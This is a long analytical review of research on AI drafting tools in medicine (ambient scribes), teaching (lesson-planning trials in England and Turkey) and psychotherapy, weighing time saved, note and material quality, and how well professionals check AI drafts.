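Physicians may have left notes unedited because the drafts needed no changes, since they had found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. About eight of the 143 unedited notes would have contained a serious error if physicians chose which drafts to leave unedited without regard to errors, and none would have if they read every draft well. We can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth because the ratings and the editing data came from different sets of notes.

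### Blinded ratings of drafts and human notes

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides healthcare to US veterans, got a much less favourable result. Its researchers recorded actors performing five primary care visits, including one about back pain and one about chest pain. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. (Federal Practitioner reports three clinicians per case, which would make 15.) Blinded raters scored each note out of 50 on a modified PDQI-9, which covered ten qualities.

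The clinicians' notes scored higher on average than the AI scribes' notes in all five cases. The gap was especially large in the back pain case, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3. Each note was rated from 1 to 5 on ten items, so the AI scribes averaged about 2 per item.

Averaged over the cases, the AI notes scored lower on every quality, and especially low on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The researchers concluded that clinicians should treat a scribe's output as a draft to review, not as a replacement for their own notes. According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, they also called for independent, vendor-neutral assessments of note quality before clinics adopt scribes widely.

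### Why the two studies give different pictures

Self-rating probably raised the UC Davis scores, but the two studies also measured different things. The UC Davis form covers errors, bias and the harm they might cause. A vague, badly organised draft could get full marks on it if it had no errors and left out nothing the doctor wanted. The same draft would do badly on the PDQI-9, which scores notes on organisation and useful content.

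The UC Davis physicians had nothing to compare their AI drafts with, so we don't know how often they make serious errors when they write their own notes. The VHA study did compare AI drafts with human notes, but its clinicians may have written better notes than they would in an ordinary clinic, because they had a recording and no patient in front of them. In the study of 49 ordinary primary care notes described earlier, clinicians left out most of the issues their patients had raised.

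The recordings were deliberately difficult. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The gap between AI and human notes was wider with noise and masks. The VHA results are therefore a poor guide to how scribes perform in a quiet room, though they matter for hospitals with noisy clinics. The difficult audio doesn't fully account for the scribes' weaker notes, because clinicians wrote better ones from the same recordings.

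The tools differed as well. UC Davis tested one scribe, while the VHA averaged the scores of 11, and its contracts barred the researchers from interpreting results for particular vendors. A few poor products could have pulled the average down. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that quality varies a good deal between vendors. Her own study of five scribes found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. Palm and colleagues studied a single company's scribe and found that its drafts scored almost as well as specialists' notes.

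Even results for a named product can go out of date quickly. Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can update a scribe without notice, so the tool a hospital has in week 15 may not behave like the one it had in week 2.

Both studies judged the AI's drafts before doctors had corrected them, so editing doesn't explain the difference between their results. The lack of editing also limits what a hospital can conclude about its records from either study. The VHA study compared unfinished AI drafts with finished human notes, but in practice doctors are supposed to correct a draft before signing it. The poor scores are a good reason not to sign drafts unread, but they don't show that doctors who use an AI scribe end up with worse notes than doctors who don't.

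The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the VHA, evidently thinks AI scribes are worth having. In 2026 it is working to extend them to every facility, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed* (2026).

### What doctors change before they sign

The value of a scribe therefore depends on what doctors do to its drafts. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have compared large numbers of drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. Their studies all come from one health system, so they are not fully independent of each other.

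In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight coders classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Most edits concerned clinical facts. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of them, symptoms in 30%, medicines in 27% and diagnoses in 26%; some edits fell into more than one group. Style changes were much rarer. One illustrative edit replaces "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg.

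These doctors were doing more than correcting spelling. But the researchers chose notes that had been edited, so the percentages describe what doctors change when they edit a note, not how often they overlook a mistake. The researchers also had no recordings of the visits, so they couldn't check whether the signed notes were correct.

For a companion study, *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 clinicians why they edit. Seventeen mentioned correcting inaccuracies, such as a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Twenty-five mentioned making the note precise enough for their specialty, and the same number mentioned meeting billing and legal requirements. Twenty-six wanted the note to read more professionally or to be quicker to review. A high edit rate may therefore partly reflect what insurers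 and lawyers expect of a note.

The interviews also give some evidence that doctors catch missing content. Several clinicians said they regularly add symptoms that the patient had denied, because the scribe tends to leave these out. Such gaps are probably among the easier ones to notice, since a doctor who always asks about chest pain will expect to see the answer in her note. She is probably less likely to notice that an unexpected remark on the way out of the room is missing, because the note has no usual place for it.

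Some clinicians complained that the drafts sounded too certain. One described saying "possibly this" and finding that the AI had written it as definite. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked for the same pattern in 62,811 pairs of draft and final note sections. They counted words such as "likely" and "may" in the passages that clinicians had reworded. In 4,803 sections, clinicians added such words to passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all of them.

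Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The reworded passages contained 49% more hedging words but also 43% more words overall, so hedges became only about 4% more frequent per word. The most common substitution, from "likely" to "possibly", fits what clinicians said in the interviews, but it occurred only 71 times, and nearly 90% of sections had no edit of this kind.

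Doctors also cut a lot from AI drafts. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, counted everyday and medical terms in more than 71,000 pairs of draft and final sections. The number of each fell by nearly 30% between draft and final note. These cuts probably make notes easier to use, but a doctor who deletes a long paragraph may also delete something that matters.

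Editing habits varied widely. Of 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 28 changed the terminology very heavily and four never changed it in any section. A hospital could check whether those four were reading their drafts by comparing a few of their notes with the recordings.

### When checking uses up the time saved

In simulations described in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each scribe's draft. A scribe saves time only if the doctor would have spent longer than that writing the note.

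Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, argue that better drafts won't necessarily solve this problem. Their tool drafts reports for patients with chronic diseases, using medication lists, readings from home devices and conversations with the patient. Three physicians rated 24 drafts from 1 to 10 on 12 questions, where 5 meant as good as writing the report by hand, their usual practice.

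The drafts averaged 4.86, and the physicians estimated that they changed only 8.3% of the content. They found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. Yet they rated the tool 4.79 for saving time and effort, not significantly different from 5. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which physicians have to verify the whole report, however good the draft is, because they remain responsible for it.

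This is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. The physicians disagreed about time, with averages of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. These averages reflect their impressions rather than measured times, and the UCSF study is a good reason not to rely on such impressions. Nobody checked whether the physicians had verified everything, and they may have reported no saving for another reason, such as an unfamiliar screen.

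The paradox, if it is real, probably affects some documents more than others. A doctor who has just seen a patient can check much of a visit note from memory, but she has to go back to the data to check a report based on weeks of blood pressure readings. This would help explain why most UCSF physicians thought their scribe saved time and these three, on average, did not.

As with replies to patients, finding no time saving could be reassuring if it means that doctors are checking the drafts. None of the time studies can show whether they are, because logs record how long doctors spend, not how carefully they read.

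### The quality of finished notes

The most useful comparison is between signed notes written with and without a scribe. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on the edited note that goes into the patient's record. A few results come close to this comparison.

In the largest trial, with 66 practitioners, researchers scored 7,966 randomly sampled notes using the PDSQI-9, the instrument for AI-generated summaries. On a scale of 1 to 5, the notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 4.83 for usefulness. The lowest average was 3.97, for drawing information together. Consultant360 summarises the result as time saved "without loss of note quality".

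The scores don't support such a firm conclusion. Afshar and Baumann present no scores for notes written without the scribe, so there is nothing to compare these averages with. They also don't specify whether the scores refer to drafts or to signed notes. In their list of trial materials, they describe the PDSQI-9 scoring as "LLM-as-a-Judge", meaning a language model gave the scores. A language model can rate thousands of notes cheaply, but it may also favour the fluent style of other language models.

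The trial's data on billing codes are stronger evidence because they come from human judges and include a comparison group without AI. Professional coders rated how well 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe, supported the diagnosis used for billing. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, substantially higher than the 5.94 for the others. However, the trial randomized only when practitioners received the scribe, not which visits they used it for, so they may have used it for visits that were easier to code. Good coding is also only one part of a good note. For example, a note can support the code for high blood pressure but list a tablet the patient has stopped taking.

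Morey and colleagues' emergency department pilot compared notes from 426 visits with an AI scribe and 284 with a human scribe. Notes made with the AI scribe were similar in quality for adults but worse for children. Doctors also wrote more of the note themselves when using the AI scribe, so these notes were not just raw drafts. The pilot covered only one department, and most doctors don't have the human scribes it used for comparison.

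These studies show no sign that scribes make adult patients' finished notes much worse, and some sign that scribes help with coding. We can't tell from them whether doctors remove most of the serious errors that the UC Davis physicians found in drafts.

### Confidence and quality in the same notes

None of these studies asked doctors how confident they were in each note they signed and then had other people rate the same notes. The UCSF study compared beliefs with measurements, but only for time. The UC Davis physicians rated quality themselves, and the VHA study had no doctors reviewing AI drafts. It is therefore unknown how closely doctors' confidence in scribe notes matches the notes' quality.

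Doctors know that scribes make mistakes. In the UCLA trial, they reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both tools. But they were judging the drafts, and a doctor who knows that her scribe sometimes invents things may still be certain, perhaps correctly, that she has fixed every invention.

Doctors may judge the quality of their notes less accurately than they judge the time they save. A doctor knows what time she goes home, but she learns of an error in a signed note only if a colleague or patient finds it and tells her, which for many errors will never happen.

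The 66-practitioner trial had most of what researchers would need to test directly whether practitioners' confidence in their notes rose faster than the notes' quality after they received the scribe. Practitioners started using it on randomly chosen dates, and the researchers sampled thousands of notes and surveyed practitioners about their trust in AI. The researchers would also have needed each practitioner to rate her confidence in a few notes a week as she signed them, before and after receiving the scribe, and blinded clinicians to rate those notes against recordings of the visits.

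## Lesson plans and teaching materials: time saved, quality and effects on pupils

Unlike most research on AI scribes, research on teachers has tested both the quality of the finished work and its effect on the people it is for. In two English trials, independent teachers judged materials that other teachers had made with or without a particular AI drafting tool. The teachers who used the tool saved time, and their materials seemed no worse. In a Turkish trial, researchers measured pupils' motivation and exam results. The pupils found their courses less interesting, and some of them did worse in exams.

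In a survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales, Australia, three quarters used AI to develop curriculum resources, according to *The Classroom AI Reality Check* from the education policy blog publicanpolicy.

### ChatGPT for science lessons

The first trial in England, funded by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), ran in the summer term of 2024. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) followed 259 science teachers in 68 schools for ten weeks. They randomly assigned half the schools to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, when preparing lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. They asked teachers in the other schools not to use any generative AI for these lessons.

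In the last five weeks, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent an average of 56.2 minutes a week preparing the lessons, 25.3 minutes (31%) less than the 81.5 minutes in the other group. Most teachers in the ChatGPT group used it for one or two activities in a lesson, such as writing a quiz, rather than to plan the whole lesson.

Miller's *History with HAL 9000* reports that five science teachers, three of whom had taught for more than 20 years, ranked the quality of 30 resources, 15 from each group, without knowing which came from the ChatGPT group. They considered whether each resource was clear, suited the age and ability of the class, engaged pupils, checked their understanding and got the science right. The resources were the versions teachers had used in lessons, so the rankings reflect those teachers' corrections as well as ChatGPT's output.

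Roy and colleagues found no evidence that the two groups' resources differed in quality. But with only 15 resources in each group, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about one standard deviation. With a difference that large, a resource from the better group would be better than one from the other group about three times out of four. The AI tool in the patent-law experiment improved drafts by less than 0.4 standard deviations, and the science panel could easily have missed an effect of that size in either direction.

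The teachers also chose which resources to submit. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, suspect that the teachers sent the ones they were happiest with. If both groups did so, the panel compared each group's best work. It would then have missed the harm from a tool that led to more bad worksheets but left the good ones as good as before.

The trial used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do. They are still good evidence that teachers could save time with a weak model without making their materials much worse.

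### Aila for primary lessons

The second English trial tested a tool designed for teachers. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* describes a chat tool based on GPT-4o that retrieves similar lessons from Oak's collection. Oak is a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. A teacher picks a year group, subject and topic. Aila then suggests a learning objective from the National Curriculum and matching activities, and the teacher refines the plan with or without Aila.

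According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*, 464 teachers of pupils aged seven to 11 in 108 schools took part. (The EEF's project page lists 86 schools, the number it had planned to recruit.) For ten weeks in the autumn term of 2025, the researchers encouraged one group to use the AI tool Aila and told the other not to. Both groups could use any other AI tool.

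Teachers in the Aila group spent about two and a half hours a week planning and preparing resources, compared with three hours and 19 minutes in the other group, a saving of about 49 minutes. Independent teachers assessed samples of the resources, and the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* describes the Aila group's as "no worse" than the other group's. The foundation's announcement of the trial, *New trial will find out if Oak's AI-powered lesson planning tool can*, said the assessors would not know whether a teacher had used Aila.

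Teachers didn't use Aila much. In the Aila group, 81% tried it at least once, but in an average week they used it for only about 7% of lessons, and use declined over the ten weeks. The EEF suggests that Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which teachers don't often need to do. Many preferred to adapt a lesson they already had, or to use another AI tool.

The trial may have made Aila look more useful than it would be in an ordinary school, because the researchers asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. Teachers in the comparison group who would normally have downloaded an Oak lesson had to find or make something else, while those with Aila could get a plan based on Oak's lessons. Part of the saving may therefore have come from access to Oak's collection rather than from AI.

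### Large savings from light use

In both English trials, teachers saved a surprising amount of time for the number of lessons in which they used the tool.

Teachers in the comparison group of the Aila trial spent 199 minutes a week on preparation. If every lesson took equally long to prepare, 7% of lessons would account for 14 minutes, so Aila couldn't have saved 49 minutes even if it had eliminated preparation for those lessons. To save that much, teachers must have used it for lessons that took at least three and a half times as long as average to prepare, or seven times as long if Aila only halved the preparation time.

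The ChatGPT trial has a milder version of the same problem. Poet and Aston report that the average teacher taught these year groups for about five hours a week and used ChatGPT for about a third of those lessons. Without AI, each hour of teaching took about 16 minutes to prepare. To save 25 minutes a week, teachers must have saved about 15 minutes for each hour of teaching they used ChatGPT to prepare, which is nearly all of the average preparation time.

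The most likely explanation is that teachers used the tools where they had most to gain. Miller notes that, of the nine schools the ChatGPT evaluators studied closely, seven planned lessons centrally, so their teachers already had slides and worksheets for every lesson. A lesson like that may need only a few minutes of preparation, while a new one could take an hour. *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) attributes the whole saving in the Aila trial to the 7% of lessons. In Hills and Henkel's podcast, Oak's chief executive, John Roberts, says planning from scratch is especially time-consuming for new teachers.

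But Aila may not account for all of the saving. Teachers in the Aila group could also use other AI tools, and the encouragement to use Aila may have led them to use these more. Teachers also recorded their own planning time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so those who had agreed to test a time-saving tool may have remembered their planning as a little quicker than it was. Weekly diaries should be more accurate than the general impressions of the physicians at UCSF, but schools have no equivalent of the computer logs that researchers used to check those impressions.

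The EEF rated the security of both trials' findings as "high". Random assignment is a good reason to believe that teachers saved time, though the exact number of minutes is less certain.

Saving planning time also doesn't necessarily mean working fewer hours. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically reported using the time for other planning or teaching tasks, or to reduce their overall workload. In a UK poll reported by Kenney (2026) in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had increased their workload.

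### Motivation and exam results in Turkey

A teacher could save time with a good-looking worksheet and still teach a worse lesson. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured the effects on pupils in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. Their analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in spring 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned whole departments within schools, 85 in all, because teachers in the same department often share materials. One group carried on as usual, which could include using AI. A second group received a tool based on GPT-4o and linked to national curriculum materials, with ready-made options for tasks such as planning lessons and writing exams. A third group received the same tool plus regular emails encouraging them to use it. Both groups with the tool also had an hour of training.

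Pupils rated how enjoyable, interesting and important they found each course, as a measure of intrinsic motivation, or the wish to learn for its own sake. This motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower in courses whose teachers had received the tool. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger when the teacher had already been using AI heavily.

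Exam results did not change significantly on average. But Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that among pupils of lower-performing teachers, attainment fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained slightly. External examiners set the exams, so differences in how teachers marked their own classes can't explain the result.

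These results are more relevant to what schools care about than ratings of worksheets, but they have some weaknesses:

- The researchers did not measure pupils' motivation before the trial. With 85 departments, random assignment should have made the groups similar, though not exactly the same.
- They classed teachers as lower-performing if their pupils had done worse than those of other teachers in the same department. A good teacher with a weak class could fall into this group, so the tool may have harmed weaker pupils rather than the pupils of weaker teachers.
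- Many pupils scored near the top of the exams. Pupils who know more than they need for full marks can learn less without losing any, so harm to the strongest pupils would be hard to detect.

The last two problems make it less certain that good teachers are safe. They don't explain away the fall in motivation, which was averaged across all the teachers who received the tool.

### Did the teachers use the drafts unedited?

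Sungu thinks stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft and revise it, while weaker teachers may use it unchanged. This would explain why only the pupils of weaker teachers did worse in exams. But according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so this is a hypothesis.

Records of how teachers used the tool give this claim some support. About two thirds of conversations were about producing materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only 16% were about instructional support, such as correcting misconceptions or adapting work for different pupils. The median conversation had two prompts from the teacher. Kirschner quotes the paper's interpretation that teachers typically accepted the output "with minimal iteration".

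However, a short conversation is weak evidence that a teacher didn't edit the result. A teacher can ask for a worksheet in one prompt, paste it into a document and spend half an hour rewriting it, and the tool would record only the prompt. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial also rarely asked it to revise its output, yet the panel found no evidence that their finished resources were worse. In the Aila trial, many teachers adapted the output before using it.

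Other explanations are plausible. Kirschner argues that teachers come to understand what they are about to teach by choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions. If so, a teacher could take a good worksheet into class and be less able to explain it. Miller similarly worries that a teacher who uses a quiz written by ChatGPT may not be ready to respond to pupils' answers. But Miller adds that the same could be true of any resource that someone else prepared, and teachers used textbooks and shared slides long before AI.

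Sungu also suggests that teachers lose their personal voice when they use generated material. The material may be "technically good enough", but lessons become a bit more boring when everything is uniform. This explanation would fit the average results better than unedited reuse does, since pupils became less motivated without learning measurably less.

Researchers could test these explanations against each other. If unedited drafts are the problem, the teachers whose pupils did worse should have changed less of each draft, and blinded raters should find more faults in their materials. If poor preparation is the problem, the materials might be fine, but the teachers would struggle when a pupil asked an unexpected question. A school would need to know which explanation is right, because checking worksheets more carefully would help with unedited drafts but not with poor preparation.

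### How all three results can be true

| | ChatGPT, England | Aila, England | Curriculum tool, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259, science | 464, primary | 193, middle and high school |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI except Aila | Any AI they would normally use |
| Typical use | One or two activities, in a third of lessons | 7% of lessons | Lecture notes, homework and exams |
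| Judged by | Blinded panel | Independent teachers | Pupils' ratings and external exams |
| Result | 31% less planning time, no quality difference found | 24% less planning time, resources no worse | Motivation down 0.11 standard deviations, no average change in exam results |

The English trials did not measure what pupils learned or how they felt about lessons, and the Turkish trial did not rate the materials. A panel that judges worksheets individually can't notice that a class has had the same kind for ten weeks. If the Turkish pupils were bored because their materials were too similar, teachers could save time and produce good individual resources while their pupils lost interest.

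The results would be compatible even if worse materials were the whole cause in Turkey. A panel would need about 1,300 resources from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, and the ChatGPT panel had 15.

How much teachers used the tools could also matter. Teachers in England used them sparingly, and the EEF reports that they used Aila alongside their existing planning rather than as a replacement for it. In Turkey, the fall in motivation was larger for teachers who had been heavy users of AI before the trial. This is a little surprising, since an extra tool should change less for someone who already uses AI a lot. Perhaps the tool led them to depend on AI even more. But heavy users may have differed from the other teachers in ways that mattered more, since the trial did not randomise past use.

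Each result depends on the comparison group. In the ChatGPT trial, the researchers compared AI with no AI. In the other two, they compared one AI tool with whatever teachers would otherwise have used, which could include other AI tools. If both groups in the Aila trial filled their lessons with bland AI-generated worksheets, the assessors would correctly have found no difference between them. For the same reason, Sungu thinks the Turkish results may understate the risk. That is right if other AI tools have the same effect on pupils. But if something about this tool caused the harm, a comparison with teachers who use no AI wouldn't necessarily show more harm.

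The design of the tools probably explains less of the difference in results. Aila and the Turkish tool both used GPT-4o and drew on approved curriculum material. The schools differed more, and English primary pupils may react quite differently from Turkish teenagers in private schools to a lesson that feels generic.

The next trial in England could provide some of the missing evidence. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes a plan to follow college teachers from February to May 2027. About half of them will share lesson materials, and researchers will observe some lessons.

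### What AI-generated lesson plans ask of pupils

In the three trials, teachers could revise a draft before using it. Trust and Maloy analysed 311 unedited AI-generated civics lesson plans. They found that 90% of the activities aimed at lower-order thinking, which includes recalling and understanding facts but not weighing evidence or building an argument.

A teacher could easily overlook that a lesson plan has too many recall questions, because nothing in it is false and it may cover the topic thoroughly. To notice the problem, she has to ask what pupils will be doing with the facts.

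The figure is hard to judge without knowing how teachers' own plans compare, though. AI makes little difference if civics teachers already devote 85% of their activities to lower-order thinking, but if they devote 50%, relying on AI gives pupils much less practice in reasoning. Pupils also need some lower-order activities, since they can't argue about a constitution before they know what it contains. Trust and Maloy also used older models than teachers have now.

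A teacher may also want a draft of only part of a lesson. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers often asked for quiz questions, which mostly test recall, and could lead the discussion themselves. The lesson as taught could then have a much smaller share of lower-order activities than the draft. But if a teacher asked for a whole plan and followed it closely, her lesson would have the same imbalance as the plan.

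### What teachers believed about quality and learning

Teachers in the ChatGPT trial did not seem to overrate their materials on average. Miller reports that, of the 69 teachers who answered a question about quality at the end, about 36 thought the quality of their resources was similar to before, 18 thought it was higher and 15 thought it was slightly lower. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Teachers using ChatGPT* notes that this agrees with the panel's verdict.

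This result is encouraging, and quite different from that for the doctors who edited flawed replies to patients and mostly thought the drafts safe. The teachers also seem to have separated usefulness from quality. In Poet and Aston's survey, 75% agreed that ChatGPT had a positive impact on their lesson planning, yet only 26% thought it had improved their resources. 35% agreed that it helped them to engage pupils, while about half neither agreed nor disagreed.

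But agreement between two averages doesn't show that individual teachers judged their own work well. The panel's result would look much the same whether the 18 who thought their resources had improved were right or were the ones whose resources had got worse. Also, only about half of the 129 teachers in the ChatGPT group answered, and those who had stopped using it may have had less reason to reply.

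The evaluators couldn't compare teachers' confidence with the quality of their worksheets because they collected opinions in one exercise and rankings in another. If they had asked teachers one more question with each submitted worksheet, they could have tested whether teachers knew which of their own worksheets were weak.

In the Aila trial, fewer than one in five teachers felt that the tool had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. The EEF suggests this may be partly because they were already confident planners. NFER, the research foundation that ran the evaluation, planned to collect data on teachers' confidence in preparing lessons. Comparing the two groups could show whether Aila raised that confidence, though a teacher who is confident in her planning generally can still be wrong about a particular worksheet.

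One teacher told Oak National Academy that they had faith in Aila because it draws on Oak's materials. That is a better reason to trust it than fluent prose, since Oak's lessons are likely to be accurate and to follow the curriculum. But a new plan built from those lessons may still not suit a particular class. Another teacher doubted that any tool could do "what I can do" better. Oak chose which comments to publish, so they don't show how common either view is.

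In the trial by Sungu and colleagues, teachers' beliefs about whether AI helps or harms pupils' learning did not change on average. However, teachers who had used AI more beforehand became more pessimistic, and those who had used it less became more optimistic. The researchers suggest that people are at first amazed that AI can respond to any request instantly, and only later notice its unintended effects.

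Sungu, who uses AI to prepare university classes, says the first output "just looks great", but on closer reading the examples and numbers don't make sense, and fixing them takes as much time as the AI saved. *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (Tes, 2026) reports a UK survey in which teachers' enthusiasm for AI was fading rapidly even as their use of it grew.

Part of the change in Turkey could be regression to the mean. People who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, and heavy users probably began with unusually favourable opinions and light users with unusually poor ones. If similar teachers without the tool moved towards the middle by as much, the tool did not cause the shift.

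If the shift is real, the heavy users' beliefs moved in the right direction, because motivation fell most in their courses. They may have noticed that their pupils were bored. The light users' optimism is harder to justify, because the average results don't suggest that pupils learned more when their teachers received the tool. These teachers may instead have been impressed by how easily it produced materials. Still, they were giving an opinion about AI in general, and some of them may have had pupils who benefited.

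This pattern doesn't fit the idea that people trust a tool more the longer they use it. A teacher sees her class react to a worksheet the next morning, whereas a doctor may never hear about an error in a note. Teachers who use AI a lot therefore have more chances to find out that it isn't working, provided they blame boredom or confusion on the material rather than the class.

### Do teachers catch the errors?

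None of the three trials planted errors in lesson materials or exam questions to see how many of them teachers would catch, as Biro and colleagues did with doctors' replies. The quality ratings don't measure this either, because a panel may find few errors in finished worksheets whether the teachers corrected them or the drafts had few.

Miller reports that in three cases in the ChatGPT trial, when panel members challenged the science in a resource, the evaluators checked the record of what ChatGPT had written. They found no inaccuracies there, so either the teachers had introduced the errors or the panel was mistaken. Three cases are very few, but they show that a school shouldn't assume every error in an AI-assisted worksheet came from the AI.

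Teachers who know less about a topic have the most to gain from a draft but are probably the least able to check it. In both English trials, teachers who were less confident in their subject knowledge saved more time. Poet and Aston point out that checking for accuracy may be a bigger task for these teachers. A biology specialist preparing a physics lesson may accept a wrong explanation of electric current because it sounds like one they half remember from school.

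This finding and the harm to pupils of weaker teachers in Turkey don't show that the teachers who save the most time do the most damage. Teachers with little confidence aren't necessarily worse teachers, and some of those in England may have saved time because the tool gave them a sound explanation they would otherwise have had to look for. To find out, researchers would have to compare quality ratings for confident and unconfident teachers, and 30 resources are too few for that.

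Pupils sometimes catch errors that teachers miss. A teacher who commented on Kirschner's essay recalled a colleague who never checked the facts in AI-generated worksheets, and a pupil who asked for help because she couldn't find an episode of a series that AI had invented. If an answer sheet gives the wrong result for a sum, a pupil will probably object before the lesson ends.

But pupils are much less likely to notice that a worksheet skips a step they need, or that its questions are too easy. They may also not challenge a false explanation of why the seasons change, because they haven't yet learned the correct one.

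## Therapy notes and treatment materials

A therapist who gives a client an AI-drafted exercise may not know for months whether it helped, whereas a teacher can see the next morning whether a worksheet worked. Even then, the therapist can't easily separate the exercise's effect from the rest of the treatment or from changes in the client's life. Researchers have therefore mostly asked other clinicians what they think of the text.

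### What therapists draft with AI

Blease, Hagström and colleagues surveyed 766 psychotherapy providers in 30 countries for *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (2026). By early 2026, 54.6% had deliberately used generative AI in their practice at least once, and most of those had used ChatGPT.

Of the 418 users, 41.9% had used AI to help plan treatment, 39.7% to write materials that explain a condition or technique to clients, and 30.6% to write session notes. Among everyone surveyed, about 23% had used it for treatment planning and about 17% for session notes.

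The sample does not represent therapists worldwide well. More than half of the respondents worked in Germany, and 98% worked in high-income countries. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and mailing lists, where people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Therapists who tried ChatGPT once and gave up also count as users.

A US survey with random sampling gives a similar figure. *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care* (Petrova, 2025) reports that 56% of 1,742 psychologists used AI in 2025, up from 29% the year before. Only about three in ten used it at least monthly. The response rate was 6.6%, so this survey could also overstate use if psychologists who like AI were more likely to respond.

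In the 30-country survey, 82.8% of users felt that AI had reduced their workload. Only 18.3% of all respondents had received AI training in the past year. Blease and colleagues did not ask whether therapists checked what the AI wrote.

AI could also draft therapists' replies in internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy, where patients work through exercises online and a therapist supports them, often by text message.

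### Why quality is hard to judge

Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TN-Eval* that quality standards for therapy notes are less developed than those for notes on physical health, and that therapists differ in style. In therapy the conversation is the treatment, so a therapist may use a technique without naming it, and a tool that works from a transcript has to infer which technique was used.

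Much of a session also goes unspoken. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) analysed comments from 354 of the survey's respondents, many of whom stressed the non-verbal and unconscious parts of therapy. If a client says she is fine about her father's visit and starts to cry, an AI scribe that only processes speech might write that she "reports feeling fine about her father's visit". The note would match the transcript but mislead the next reader by leaving out the crying.

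A tidy note can lose meaning even when the client's exact words are available. If a client says "I suppose I could call her", a draft might record that he agreed to call his sister. His reluctance may have been the most important part of the exchange, and the therapist may need to remember it if the client arrives next week without having called. Doctors have complained that their scribes also make tentative remarks sound definite.

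### Trust in the tool and trust in oneself

Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026), in *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, interviewed 18 US psychotherapists about what they would let AI do. The therapists were comfortable using it for tasks they saw as low-stakes and could supervise, such as brainstorming or drafting homework. They trusted it much less with clinical judgement. One used ChatGPT for other work but relied on people to help her understand what was going wrong for a client.

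The therapists trusted the tool largely because they were confident that they could steer it and review its output. "I trust myself to be a good prompter," one said. This is more sensible than trusting whatever the AI writes, but it protects clients only if therapists review drafts well. Most of the doctors who edited flawed replies to patients also considered the drafts safe, and they missed two thirds of the planted errors.

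Kuang and colleagues warn that people can feel in control of an AI when they are not. A therapist who tells the model that her client avoids conflict will probably get a plan based on that idea. The plan may feel like a second opinion, although it only elaborates on her own.

The therapists had volunteered and may have been unusually interested in AI, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these views are. Therapists made similar comments in a small trial of a different tool. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) had 14 therapists try AI summaries of a simulated client's homework. Eight reported strong trust in the summaries, and therapists attributed their trust largely to the low risk of the task. Some checked the summaries against the client's own entries. Others found it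 hard to imagine that the tool could hallucinate, because it linked its statements to those entries. The trial assessed usability and trust but not the accuracy of the summaries.

### Is documentation low-stakes?

Brainstorming is low-stakes because a therapist can discard a bad idea. Documentation is harder to classify. Kuang and colleagues give it as an example of a low-stakes task in their abstract, but list "official clinical documentation" among the high-stakes tasks in their results.

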